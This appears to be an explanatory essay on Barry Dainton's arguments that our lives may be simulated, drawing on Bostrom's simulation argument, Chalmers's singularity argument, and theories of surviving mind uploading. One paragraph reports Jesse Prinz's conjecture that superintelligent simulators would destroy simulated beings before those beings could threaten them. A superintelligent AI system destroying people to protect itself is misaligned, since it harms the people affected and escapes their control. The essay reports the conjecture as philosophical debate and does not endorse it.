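# Barry Dainton on simulated lives, the singularity and surviving uploading

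## What does Dainton mean by a simulated life, and what ideas does he start from?

Barry Dainton is a professor of philosophy at the University of Liverpool. He wrote his Oxford doctorate on the nature of the self, and the university's *Barry Dainton* lists the unity of consciousness, especially its temporal features, among his continuing interests. Durham University's *Professor Barry Dainton* (2010) describes his book *Stream of Consciousness* (2000) as an attempt to characterise the structure of ordinary experience. Since 2002 he has also written about whether the lives we seem to be living are simulated. In the best-known version of that idea, we are programs running on a future computer. Dainton doubts that a program could have experiences, but he argues that our lives may be simulated anyway.

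Dainton develops his argument in three texts. In *Innocence Lost*, Dainton (2002) set out to broaden an argument by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose own article was not yet in print. "On Singularities and Simulations" (2012) is one of the commentaries that the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* gathered on an article by the philosopher David Chalmers about superintelligent machines. The guest editor, Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, traces the project to a conversation with Chalmers at a party after the 2010 Tucson consciousness conference. Chalmers responded to 26 contributions in *The Singularity: A Reply* and placed Dainton's among the sympathetic ones. In *Natural evil*, Dainton (2018) expanded a short passage of the 2002 paper into an article on the philosophy of religion. He argues that a believer troubled by the suffering that disease and earthquakes cause can suppose that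 imperfect programmers, not God, designed our world.

### Bostrom's simulation argument

Dainton opens the 2002 paper with ten people in separate rooms, each watching a soap opera. One is watching real actors, and the other nine are watching a computer-generated film that looks exactly the same. A viewer with only the screen to go by should put the chance of watching real actors at one in ten. The simulation argument applies this reasoning to whole lives: if enough simulated lives like ours are ever created, ours is probably one of them.

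The careful version comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*. He imagines a "posthuman" civilisation, one that has acquired most of the technology that physical law allows, and supposes that it might run ancestor-simulations, each covering the entire mental history of humankind. He then argues that at least one of these propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilisation at our level reaches the posthuman stage.
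2. Almost no posthuman civilisation is interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The reasoning rests on one formula:

$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P \, f_I \, N_I}{f_P \, f_I \, N_I + 1}$$

Here $f_{sim}$ is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations, $f_P$ is the fraction of human-level civilisations that become posthuman, $f_I$ is the fraction of those that are interested in ancestor-simulations, and $N_I$ is the average number of such simulations that an interested civilisation runs. The 1 in the denominator stands for each civilisation's unsimulated history. The number of people per history appears in every term, so it cancels.

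Suppose one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, one in ten of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs 1,000. The product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10, so $f_{sim}$ is 10/11, or about 91%. If interest falls to one in 100,000, the product drops to 0.001 and the simulated share to about 0.1%. But Bostrom thinks 1,000 is absurdly low. He estimates that simulating all of human mental history would take roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, and a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² every second. If each interested civilisation runs a billion simulations, the simulated share is 99.9% even with interest at one in 100,000. When $N_I$ is that large, the fraction is small only if $f_P$ or $f_I$ is very close to zero.

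Bostrom uses another premise to move from a fraction of observers to a belief about oneself. If a fraction $x$ of people like you are simulated, and nothing you know bears on which group you belong to, your confidence that you are simulated should be $x$. He compares this to having a stretch of junk DNA with no outward signs. If 30% of people have it and you have never been tested, you should be 30% confident that you have it. Bostrom recommends spreading one's confidence roughly evenly over the three propositions, rather than concluding that we are simulated.

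The formula has a flaw, which Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) found and repaired in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*. It assumes that all civilisations have the same number of people before the posthuman stage. Suppose only two civilisations ever exist. One has a billion people and dies out; the other has a million and then runs ten simulations of its history. The formula gives 5/6, or 83%, but the true share is ten million simulated people out of 1,011 million, about 1%. One repair is to assume that pre-posthuman populations do not differ by an astronomical factor between civilisations that run simulations and those that don't. The other is to compare only people at our own point in history, for example those whose births have a given rank in order of closeness to the first one-megahertz processor. Dainton's estimates avoided this problem because from the start he compared lives of the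 early twenty-first century with simulated lives of the same type.

### Chalmers on superintelligence and uploading

Bostrom's posthumans are simply very capable minds. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), the article Dainton was commenting on, gives a reason to expect such minds, perhaps within centuries. A singularity in this sense is a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems designs a more intelligent one. The core of the reasoning comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than us at all intellectual tasks would design better machines than we can.

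Chalmers writes AI for artificial intelligence of at least human level, AI+ for intelligence beyond the most intelligent human, and AI++ for intelligence as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. These were cautious timescales in 2010, when many enthusiasts were already predicting that the whole process would take decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that we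 will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. He supports the second by arguing that we will probably reach AI by a method we can extend, such as machine learning, and the third by arguing that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligence.

The last of these ideas is the most open to challenge. According to Awret, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design. Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, pointed out that ever smaller improvements can approach a ceiling. Chalmers replied that his own definitions set a minimum size for each improvement. This is fair as a point of logic, but it leaves open whether a machine can always produce a successor that is at least that much better.

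Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour in this part of his case, so someone who thinks computers are not conscious can accept the whole argument. The question of consciousness becomes unavoidable once people want to join the machines by uploading, which means moving a mind from a brain to a computer.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from the earlier article, classifies uploading by its timing and by what happens to the brain. Gradual uploading replaces the brain part by part. In the version people discuss most, tiny devices each learn the behaviour of one neuron and then replace it. Instant uploading scans the brain and starts the copy at once, while delayed uploading leaves an interval between the two. Uploading is destructive if it destroys the brain, as when technicians freeze and slice it, record each layer and build a computer model from the records. Nondestructive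 uploading would leave the living brain intact, but it needs a kind of scanner that doesn't exist yet. Chalmers adds reconstructive uploading, which rebuilds a mind from whatever records of it remain. Whether the person survives uploading is a separate question from whether the upload is conscious, and Dainton has his own theory of survival.

### Would the program have experiences?

Ancestor-simulations and uploads both depend on the assumption that a computer would have conscious experience if it reproduced the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, perhaps down to single synapses. Bostrom calls this assumption substrate-independence and takes it as given.

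Functionalism supports this most directly. It holds that having a mind is a matter of having the right causal organisation, whatever the material. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state injury typically produces and that in turn produces wincing, complaint and the wish for relief, so a silicon system with such a state is in pain. Chalmers holds a weaker version, non-reductive functionalism, which is also enough for Bostrom. He thinks experience is something more than physical organisation, but that laws of nature link the two, so that the same organisation always brings the same experience.

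Chalmers's main argument for his version uses gradual uploading. If someone's neurons were replaced one at a time with silicon parts that behave identically, the person would go on talking and acting exactly as before. Their experience would have to vanish suddenly, fade gradually, or stay. If it vanished suddenly, swapping one tiny component would have ended a full conscious life. If it faded, the person might at some point see only in black and white while still sincerely reporting colour. Chalmers finds both incredible and concludes that experience stays. The argument has some force, but a determined opponent can accept the fading. Because the silicon parts are designed to keep the outputs unchanged, the person's reports would stay the same whether or not experience was fading.

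Dainton opposes reductive functionalism because he thinks it leaves out the intrinsic qualities of experience, which make it experience in the first place. He finds the reply that these qualities are irrelevant or illusory "entirely unpersuasive". One rival view is Cartesian dualism, which holds that the mind is an immaterial substance that no program could create. Some materialists, including John Searle, think consciousness depends on the brain's biology, so a simulated brain is no more conscious than a simulated rainstorm is wet. (Chalmers also uses the rainstorm example, but he thinks consciousness is less like wetness than like being a computer, and a simulated computer really is a computer.) In 2002, Dainton does not choose among the rivals. He notes that the qualities of experience may be material properties, and that if materialism is true, silicon chips might conceivably produce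 consciousness, though the chance is probably remote.

A person who thinks the programs would be unconscious can reject all three of Bostrom's propositions. They can expect our descendants to run billions of ancestor-simulations and still deny that we live in one, because the simulations would contain no observers to count. Bostrom openly assumes otherwise, so his argument works only for people who share that assumption.

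### Dainton's kinds of simulated life

Dainton's definition avoids the limit. He calls an experience simulated if non-standard methods produce it in a controlled way. The methods need not involve computers, and simulated experiences are real experiences. An ordinary dream does not count because nobody controls it, but it would count if a drug let the sleeper choose the setting and the role. A life, or part of one, is virtual if it consists entirely of simulated experiences.

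A simulation is complete if every aspect of experience is artificial, and partial if only some aspects are. Dainton's example of a partial simulation is waking in your own bed and seeing your room in the usual way, but with Napoleon's memories and character in place of yours.

Dainton relies most on the distinction between hard and soft simulations. A soft simulation, or S-simulation, is a stream of consciousness that a computer generates by running a program. Future versions of the characters in the computer game *The Sims* would be an example if they were conscious. A hard simulation, or H-simulation, comes from controlling the brain that has the experience. For example, implants might stimulate the sensory cortex of someone lying on a couch, giving them the experience of flying a plane through narrow mountain passes. This subject is certainly conscious, since an ordinary brain produces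 the experience. Dainton admits that the boundary may blur where neurons and artificial parts sustain one mind together, as they would in a half-finished gradual upload.

In the 2018 article, Dainton renames the soft kind Type-1 and the computer-controlled hard kind Type-2. He adds Type-3, an artificial physical world like the town built as a television set in the film *The Truman Show*. Truman's experiences would not count as simulated under the 2002 definition, because his brain produces them in the standard way from real objects.

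Three more distinctions apply to both hard and soft simulations. In an active simulation, the subjects choose for themselves, as freely as anyone can, so the pilot on the couch may turn back. In a passive one, the program fixes everything in advance, including the experience of deciding to fly on. A communal simulation has several subjects with minds of their own in one environment, as in the film *The Matrix*, while an individual simulation has a single subject, and the other people are just part of the environment. A subject may also keep an original psychology or receive a replacement. For example, an office worker in the twenty-second century might spend two days in a virtual England during the Napoleonic wars, either as herself or believing for the duration that she was born in the 1780s.

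The case in which the traveller goes as herself fits awkwardly with Dainton's earlier discussion, which gives a virtual environment combined with one's own psychology as an example of a *partial* simulation. This is a minor problem for him, because a traveller who remembers the twenty-second century could not be one of us.

Three two-way choices give eight combinations, and hard or soft methods might produce each, which makes sixteen. Dainton then rules out the four that are both passive and communal, leaving twelve. Many people could have matching hallucinations of the same battle, each in a scripted role, but nothing one of them did would affect another, and he does not think that amounts to a community. His definitions also exclude these four, because communal subjects must have minds of their own and passive subjects have only apparent psychologies.

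| | Original psychology | Replacement psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Active, individual | hard or soft | hard; soft only in a special case |
| Active, communal | hard or soft | hard; soft only in a special case |
| Passive, individual | hard or soft | hard; soft only in a special case |
| Passive, communal | ruled out | ruled out |

The special case follows from a remark that Dainton makes in passing and does not apply to his total. He says the contrast between original and replacement psychology holds only for subjects who have, or once had, a non-virtual life. Anyone who has existed only in virtual worlds, including every native of an ancestor-simulation, has an original psychology by definition. A soft subject with a replacement psychology would therefore have to be someone who once lived in the ordinary way and has survived uploading to a computer. If uploading produces only a copy, the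 copy is a new subject with no non-virtual past, and its psychology counts as original however faithfully it reproduces someone else's. So there are twelve kinds of virtual life if people can survive uploading, and nine if they cannot.

Dainton could keep his twelve by loosening the remark. A conscious program might live for forty years as a fisherman in one simulation before its makers overwrite the fisherman's memories and character with a banker's. This seems to count as replacement even though the fisherman's life was virtual too.

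## Why does Dainton think we may be simulated even if computers cannot be conscious?

Six of the twelve kinds of virtual life are hard simulations, and the 2002 argument depends on them. Anyone who shares Dainton's doubts about conscious programs can disregard soft simulations, however many there are. They can't disregard hard simulations, because in those a living brain produces the experience. If enough people spend enough time hallucinating lives like ours, we have to ask whether we are among them.

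### Implants and drugs

Dainton imagines children a century from now growing up with implants that develop along with their brains. Some implants supply sights and sounds, and others in the motor cortex detect how the person intends to move, so that a computer can move a virtual body to match. False memories temporarily override the real ones, so the person believes she is living an ordinary life in the early twenty-first century.

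A materialist might object that a brain so full of wiring would stop producing consciousness. Dainton admits that we know too little to rule this out, but he thinks it unlikely because the implants would trigger neurons without replacing them, and scientists could already trigger neurons on a small scale in 2002. Dualists are no better placed to avoid his conclusion. Even if experiences occur in an immaterial mind, what we see and hear depends on the brain, and brain damage can destroy memories permanently. Dainton infers that our memories probably depend on information stored in the brain. Someone who controlled the brain could then give a person of the twenty-third century the apparent memories of a person of the twenty-first.

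Dainton also describes a method that needs no computer. People who watch a film set in the seventeenth century sometimes dream about the period soon afterwards, and the dream can have its own depth. A safe drug might let people enter such a state at will and steer it. Some reading or an old soap opera could supply the setting. Dainton knows of no philosophical view of the mind that rules this out, and he thinks the method might be available quite soon.

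Memory is the weak point in both methods. The effects of brain damage show that memories depend on the brain, but not that anyone could give a person a coherent new past. Dreams come closer to showing this, since dreamers often accept a false past without question. However, Dainton finds his own dreams less vivid and detailed than waking life, so he doubts that ordinary dreams could pass for lives like ours. The drug would have to make dreams much more stable.

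Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, also consider what follows if simulations need brains. They start from panpsychism, the view that basic matter has some form of experience, and panqualityism, the view that it has the qualities we find in experience without anyone experiencing them. They argue that if either is true, we may be able to live in a simulation only as brains in vats, which makes it unlikely that we live in one. But Dainton's travellers are ordinary people taking a day off, not brains in vats, so the chance that we are simulated depends on how many of them there will be and how often they go.

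Functionalists reject the doubt about soft simulations. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) puts the burden of proof on the doubters. If they think biology matters, they must specify the structure that a simulation leaves out, and a better simulation could then include it. Dainton cannot specify this structure, since he thinks nobody knows which brain processes produce consciousness, but he doesn't need to for hard simulations.

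### What happens to Bostrom's three alternatives

People who think programs are unconscious could reject all three of Bostrom's alternatives, but they cannot dismiss hard simulations in the same way. In place of Bostrom's alternatives, Dainton describes a tension between three beliefs:

- A: Humankind has a long and successful future ahead.
- B: People will be able to create realistic simulated experience of any known type of human life, and will do so often.
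- C: You and I are living in the early twenty-first century.

The more confident you are of A and B, the less confident you should be of C.

Dainton has to assume more about the future than Bostrom does. Bostrom's planet-sized computer could simulate all of human mental history in well under a second, so a single civilisation with a passing interest in simulation might produce more simulated lives than real ones. A hard simulation, however, occupies a real brain for as long as it lasts. Each simulated day takes up a day of somebody's life, so it may take a very long time to accumulate enough of them for Dainton's argument to work.

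### Counting simulated days

Few people would want to spend a whole life in the past, so Dainton counts days rather than lives. Six billion people living through 2002 would have just over 2 × 10¹² real days between them. Suppose that once hard simulations become commonplace, everyone takes one day-long trip to 2002 in their lifetime. Ten thousand generations of ten billion people would then produce 10¹⁴ simulated days, about fifty for every real one. If you seem to be living through a day in 2002, the chance that you really are is about one in fifty. A million generations of a hundred billion people would produce 10¹⁷ simulated days, or 50,000 for every real one. Even if only one person in a thousand took the trip, this larger population would still produce fifty simulated days for every real one.

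Only trips that replace the traveller's memories count. The days on these trips must also resemble the ones people actually lived in 2002, most of which would make dull holidays.

The choice of year matters more. Dainton has every future person visit the same year, and he does not work out what happens if they spread their visits over history. If the 10¹⁴ trips in his first case fall evenly over 5,000 years, 2002 receives 2 × 10¹⁰ of them, equal to 1% of the real days lived that year. Someone who seems to be living in 2002 would then be about 99% likely to be right. In his larger case, simulated days would still outnumber real ones by ten to one if the visits were spread in the same way.

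| Case | Simulated days of 2002 | Simulated days per real day |
|---|---|---|
| Dainton's first case | 10¹⁴ | 50 |
| Dainton's larger case | 10¹⁷ | 50,000 |
| Larger case, one person in 1,000 goes | 10¹⁴ | 50 |
| First case, spread over 5,000 years | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.01 |
| Larger case, spread over 5,000 years | 2 × 10¹³ | 10 |

The low figure would rise if people took more trips or favoured our period. One day in a lifetime is not much for a society that enjoys such trips, and if each person took a hundred, the odds in the first case, where trips are spread out, would be even again. Dainton also expects our period to attract more visitors than most. He thinks we are losing an innocence, the belief that only far-fetched sceptical possibilities could cut us off from the world around us, and some of our descendants might want to experience that loss. But with one trip per person, even odds would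 require 2% of all trips to go to 2002, a hundred times its equal share. If every year from 2001 to 2025 drew that many, this quarter-century would take half of all trips.

People in thinly populated periods have more reason to suspect that they are simulated. In a year when only sixty million people were alive, 2 × 10¹⁰ trips would be enough to match the real days one for one.

### The Doomsday argument

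The Doomsday argument is a separate challenge to Belief A. The physicists Brandon Carter and Richard Gott and the philosopher John Leslie developed it, reasoning from our place in the order of births that humankind will probably die out fairly soon.

Suppose that 100 billion people have been born so far, and compare two futures. In the short one, the total reaches 200 billion, and in the long one it reaches 100 trillion, the number of future people in Dainton's first case. If you are a random member of the species, your chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two in the short future and one in 1,000 in the long one. The fact that you are among them therefore favours the short future by 500 to one. If you began by thinking the two equally likely, you should now be almost certain that humanity will end soon.

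Critics dispute whether people may treat themselves as random samples in this way. Dainton leaves that open and questions the premise that you live when you seem to. Someone who believes A and B should think it likely that they are living later than they seem to be, in the long period when most human-type streams of consciousness occur. A typical person would live in that period, so the Doomsday reasoning gives the optimist no reason to abandon A.

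This reply is weaker for hard simulations than Dainton suggests. You know that your day *seems* to be in the early twenty-first century, and such days are rare even in his long future. If people live for 25,000 days and spend one of them on a trip to 2002, only one day in 25,000 is like ours. The trips make days like ours about fifty times more common than they would otherwise be, so the odds against the long future fall from 500 to one to about ten to one. The Doomsday argument therefore still has some force, though much less. Soft ancestor-simulations would support the reply better, because they might be so numerous that most human-type experience was simulated history, but Dainton suspects that they would be unconscious.

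### Other worlds and aliens

Even if humanity dies out early, we might still be simulated, because the simulators need not be human. According to the philosopher David Lewis's modal realism, every logically possible world is as real as ours. Some of these worlds contain infinitely many brains in vats with experiences like ours, but there would also be infinitely many real Earths. Dainton suggests pairing each simulated life with a real one, which would make the odds of being real fifty-fifty at best. The pairing cannot establish this, because with infinite collections one could equally match two simulated lives to each real one. Dainton doesn't rely much on this argument, since few philosophers accept modal realism.

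A less extravagant possibility is that aliens are simulating us. Radio signals strong enough for a distant civilisation to detect have been leaving Earth since about 1936. They carry television programmes and may eventually include a human DNA sequence. Alien historians might use them to simulate our final centuries repeatedly, changing the conditions to see how we could have survived. They could do this even if we were extinct before the signals arrived. Dainton thinks this should most worry people who believe programs can be conscious, but that others should worry too. Aliens might also use the signals to guide controlled hallucinations of their own, in which case our experience is human life as a non-human mind imagines it. This would be possible only if an alien brain could have experiences like ours, and nobody knows whether one could.

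### Bans and simulations within simulations

Future generations will also know the simulation argument, and they might ban lifelike simulations out of self-interest, since without a ban they could not rule out that their own lives are simulated. Dainton doubts that they will, because a ban would be unpopular with people used to ever more lifelike entertainment and the businesses that sell it. Most people will not take the argument seriously until they have been on a simulated trip themselves, and by then billions of simulated days will already exist. A ban would also have to last forever. A generation that gave up the technology could never be sure that its successors would not bring it back, so it would lose the benefits and gain very little protection.

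*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* argues that simulators have a stronger motive for restraint. If the inhabitants of a simulation can create simulations of their own, there may be many levels, and the computers in the unsimulated world must support them all with finite capacity. A civilisation that cannot tell whether it is simulated therefore takes a risk when it creates conscious simulations. It might overload the computers that sustain it, or whoever runs them might shut it down as a precaution. The article concludes that advanced civilisations will probably hold back, which gives us reason to doubt that we are simulated.

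This barely affects the hard simulations. If we are already programs, a computer is producing our experiences whatever we do, and a person who takes a drug and hallucinates 2002 need not require much more computation than one who stays awake. Hard simulations also don't multiply through nesting, because someone who dreams of taking the drug and then dreams again has one brain and one stream of consciousness throughout.

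For soft simulations, nesting also means that running simulations ourselves could be evidence against our being simulated, although it is commonly believed to show that we probably are. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2021) imagines an unsimulated world that creates 100 simulated worlds, each of which creates 100 more. If we count worlds, the odds that ours is simulated start at 10,100 to one. Only 101 of the worlds, about 1%, contain simulations, and one of those is the unsimulated world, so finding simulations in our own world would lower the odds to 100 to one.

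### What a singularity adds

By 2012 Dainton was discussing a future that might include a singularity, which Awret reports he thinks is certainly not out of the question. According to Awret, much of Dainton's article examines whether we are already uploads in a virtual world, and Dainton concludes that the chance that we are may be a good deal higher than it seems. A singularity is relevant to belief B because superintelligent systems would presumably be much better than we are at building virtual worlds, and on Chalmers's timetable they could exist within centuries.

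According to Chalmers, the philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in the same symposium that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, and we are probably simulations created by superintelligent beings. Prinz thought those beings would probably destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them, so we should not expect to reach superintelligence ourselves.

Chalmers answered that most simulations will probably run with nobody watching. Superintelligent scientists might leave millions of simulated universes running overnight and collect the statistics in the morning. They might also be able to seal unobserved simulations well enough that the inhabitants would pose little danger. Both Chalmers's answer and Prinz's claim that the simulators would destroy us are guesses about the simulators' habits. Prinz's conclusion depends on his claim as well as on the simulation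 argument, and the simulation argument does not support that claim.

### Can a simulated person trust the evidence?

The argument uses scientific evidence to cast doubt on the circumstances in which we gathered it. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, accuses Bostrom of trusting some evidence and ignoring better evidence. Bostrom needs good evidence about the physical limits of computing to show that there could be many simulations. But he must also assume that we have no evidence about whether we are simulated, not even evidence that we have physical hands. If we had such evidence, our confidence that we are simulated should not simply equal the proportion of people who are simulated. Yet our evidence about our own hands seems at least as good as our evidence about planet-sized computers.

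One reply is that Bostrom's argument succeeds whether or not we are simulated. If we are, the conclusion is already true, and if we aren't, the evidence about computers is sound. Birch tests this reply by changing Bostrom's junk DNA example. In his version, you hear that 60% of people carry the sequence, but only non-carriers reliably receive the true figure. If you have no reason to think you are a non-carrier, you have no reason to believe the figure. If you do have a reason, you have evidence about your own case, so you should not simply set your confidence that you carry the sequence at 60%.

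This criticism applies less to Dainton, because hard simulations don't depend on the limits of computing. He still needs evidence that brains sustain experience and that humankind may last for thousands of generations. A traveller's evidence about such things is only as reliable as the simulation's history. A trip designed to teach history would probably depict 2002 roughly accurately, but one designed for fun might not.

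Thomas repairs the argument by asking only what we should expect if we are *not* simulated, when we can take our evidence at face value. On that supposition, we estimate the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people like us, weighting each possible ratio by its probability. If we know nothing else that bears on the matter, then

$$\frac{P(\text{simulated})}{P(\text{not simulated})} \geq E(\text{ratio} \mid \text{not simulated})$$

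where $P$ is probability and $E$ is the expected value. Suppose that, if you are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that no simulated people like you ever exist and a 10% chance that there are 100 for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Being unsimulated in a world without simulations is nine times as likely as being unsimulated in a world with them. In the world with them, being simulated is 100 times as likely as being unsimulated. The three possibilities have weights of 9, 1 and 100, so the odds that you are simulated are 100 to 10, or ten to one.

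Thomas writes about computer simulations, but the same mathematics applies to Dainton's days. Someone who gives his first case a 10% chance, and is otherwise sure that nobody will ever visit 2002, gets an expected ratio of five, and so odds of five to one that today is simulated. Giving the larger case a chance of one in 1,000 leads to odds of fifty to one. The method therefore gives very unlikely futures a lot of weight if they contain enough simulations. Thomas acknowledges that it also depends on our having no further evidence. For example, if we know that our universe is vast and mostly lifeless, and most simulated universes only look that way, this knowledge is evidence that we are not simulated. Thomas's most direct reply is to restrict our evidence to how things appear.

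Dainton considers the date the most important piece of evidence. In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, Schwarz finds it odd to predict simulated people in the future and then infer that we are among them. Schwarz objects, "But I know that I'm not in the future!" The science behind the prediction belongs to a body of knowledge that also includes the current year. Schwarz thinks the mistake is to divide our confidence evenly between ordinary and deceptive situations, because rational people give deceptive situations almost no credence from the start. Schwarz admits that this begs the question against someone who believes we are simulated, but sees no need to argue on a sceptic's terms.

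The objection is especially serious for hard simulations. Chalmers holds that the tables and trees in a computer simulation may be real, so an inhabitant need not be deceived about them. That defence does not apply to a private hallucination of 2002. Still, Schwarz's rule is too strong. If clinics already sold trips with replaced memories, and half the population took one every year, it would be rash to give almost no credence to being on one. Dainton's difficulty is that, as far as we can tell, no such clinics exist, so he has to argue from ones that people might build.

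Philosophers still disagree widely about how likely it is that we are simulated. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios Reply to Chalmers*, rejects Chalmers's estimate of at least 25% or so and does not take the hypothesis seriously as an account of our situation. Chalmers (2024) notes that Godfrey-Smith says little about simulators' motives or about "biosims", biological beings connected to a simulation, and more about whether a computer could reproduce a human mind. Biosims are the closest thing in that exchange to Dainton's hard simulations.

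## Could a person survive being uploaded?

Whether people can survive uploading only slightly changes Dainton's count of virtual lives, but it matters a great deal to someone about to be uploaded. The upload might be conscious, remember your childhood and carry on with your plans, yet still be a new person who came into existence as you died. Chalmers compares this to having a twin who matches you molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states, since you would still be dead if someone killed you and spared the twin.

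### Two kinds of continuity

In the seventeenth century John Locke argued that a person lasts as long as the same consciousness does, whatever happens to body or soul. Most of his modern followers, including Derek Parfit, understand this as psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memories, beliefs, intentions and character traits in which earlier states cause later ones. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34% favoured a psychological view and 17% a biological one, on which survival requires the same brain or organism. If any kind of cause will do, the psychological view suggests that you could survive being uploaded. A computer model built from a scan of your brain would have your memories because you had them.

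In *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, Dainton and Bayne (2005) stay close to Locke but replace psychological continuity with phenomenal continuity, a relation between experiences themselves. When you listen to a tune, each moment of hearing flows into the next. This flow could continue even if your memories and character changed completely, and they argue that it is what matters for survival.

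Dainton and Bayne begin with a puzzle from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Suppose a machine swaps the memories and characters of two people. It is natural to think each has moved into the other's body. Now suppose someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, but that a machine will first replace your memories and character with another person's. You would probably still be terrified, even though this is just one half of the swap. Dainton and Bayne think the puzzle goes away once we separate continuity of consciousness from continuity of memory and character. We can imagine the swap as moving each stream of consciousness along with the memories, and the torture case as leaving the stream where it is while the memories change. In both cases, we expect to go where the stream goes.

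*The Phenomenal Self*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes two more thought experiments from Dainton's 2008 book on the self. In one, tiny devices replace your cells one by one while you remain conscious. Dainton thinks you would survive but no longer be an animal, so he rejects the view that people are essentially animals. In the other, a machine uses a complete map of your cells to build exact replicas of you. They are conscious and have your psychology, but your experiences don't flow into theirs. Dainton concludes that phenomenal continuity explains our survival better than psychological continuity does. He also thinks a self can exist with very limited mental capacities, even without the ability to reason or form intentions.

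### Surviving a dreamless night

Streams of consciousness stop during dreamless sleep, so an account of the self based only on them would imply that we die most nights. In *The Phenomenal Self* (2008), Dainton avoids this by treating a self as a system of capacities for experience. Your capacities to see and hear belong to one self because, when you use both, the sights and sounds occur together in one stream. A sleeping brain keeps these capacities even though it isn't using them.

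C-continuity extends this idea across gaps in consciousness. As Chalmers reports the definition, experiences before and after a gap are C-continuous if and only if they would have belonged to a single stream had the systems between them been conscious throughout.

Suppose you fall asleep while thinking about a train, sleep without dreaming, and wake to the sound of rain. Your brain was there all night, and a loud noise could have woken it at any time. If it had stayed conscious, each experience would have flowed into the next, from your thought about the train to the sound of the rain. The thought and the sound are therefore C-continuous, and you are the person who fell asleep.

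Suppose that a fire destroys your brain at midnight and a machine builds an exact replica at six. The replica wakes at seven, hears the rain and seems to remember the train. But for six hours nothing existed that could have been conscious, so no stream of consciousness could have connected your thoughts before the fire to the sound of the rain. On Dainton's account, the person who wakes is therefore someone else.

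A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that capacities for experience can explain how a person survives a gap in consciousness. The range of experiences open to you may change overnight, and many other people may have the same range, so the range alone can't show which of them is you. The reviewer thinks Dainton needs causal connections across the gap to settle this, but Dainton excludes them. The point about change is weak, because in the passage the review quotes, Dainton says only that keeping the same range is *enough* for survival, not that it is necessary. C-continuity partly answers the point about other people. Your neighbour may be able to have all the same experiences as you, but if both of you had stayed awake, your experiences would not have flowed into hers. However, the definition of C-continuity refers to "the systems between" two experiences, and Dainton still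 has to explain what makes a series of systems the right one.

### Gradual and destructive uploading

Chalmers imagines uploading a man called Dave by replacing 1% of his brain with silicon every month for 100 months. It is hard to see how any one month's change could turn Dave into someone else. To make the strongest case, Chalmers keeps Dave conscious throughout. Replacing one neuron doesn't interrupt his consciousness, so it continues from moment to moment and forms one stream from beginning to end. Chalmers infers that Dave survives.

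According to Chalmers, Dainton agrees because the stream of consciousness, or the potential for one, continues throughout. In his 2008 book, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dainton writes that if your capacities for experience are unchanged, you survive "even if one's brain has been turned into a lump of silicates". He thinks destructive uploading is different because freezing and slicing a brain destroys its potential for consciousness, and the computer started up later has a new stream.

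Dainton's view is easier to understand if the original survives. Suppose a scanner copies Dave without harming him. Chalmers calls the one with the old brain BioDave and the one running on a computer DigiDave. BioDave seems to be Dave, and he would expect to keep Dave's house and friends. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. Dainton can accept this reasoning because no stream of consciousness ever connected Dave to DigiDave. Followers of Parfit can reply that Dave survives as both.

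Dainton has more trouble with cases in which a stream really does divide. Suppose surgeons gradually split your brain while you are awake, and each half continues your stream in a new body. The two resulting people are distinct, so it seems that they can't both be you. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dainton responds by comparing such cases with time travel. When a time traveller meets her younger self, there are two bodies but only one person. In the same way, you might live two lives at once after the split. The comparison is imperfect, because the traveller's younger self will later become the older one, while neither half of a divided person becomes the other. Dainton therefore has to accept that one life can have separate branches.

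His approval of gradual uploading also depends on whether the new hardware can sustain consciousness, which Dainton doubted in 2002. If he was right, gradual uploading removes Dave's capacities for experience bit by bit until none are left. Anyone who thinks that silicon consciousness is only a remote possibility should think the same of surviving the procedure. If silicon can be conscious, however, people can enter soft simulations by gradual uploading. SelfAwarePatterns acknowledges in *Mind uploading and continuity* (2025) that the technology doesn't exist yet, but sees no ultimate obstacle unless the mind is partly non-physical.

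### Waking up with another personality

Dainton warns that if you are in a hard simulation now, your present personality may be as artificial as your surroundings. You might wake in the twenty-third century with someone else's memories and tastes, and no attachment to anyone you love now.

Many psychological accounts imply that you would not survive this. The person who woke would be the traveller who had set out on the trip, and you would have existed only while it lasted. Dainton notes that you would survive on his own account, first published in "Survival and Experience" (1995). The same brain keeps its capacity for consciousness before, during and after the trip, so one subject lives through all of it. A native of a soft simulation could not survive in this way, because they have no sleeping body to wake up in.

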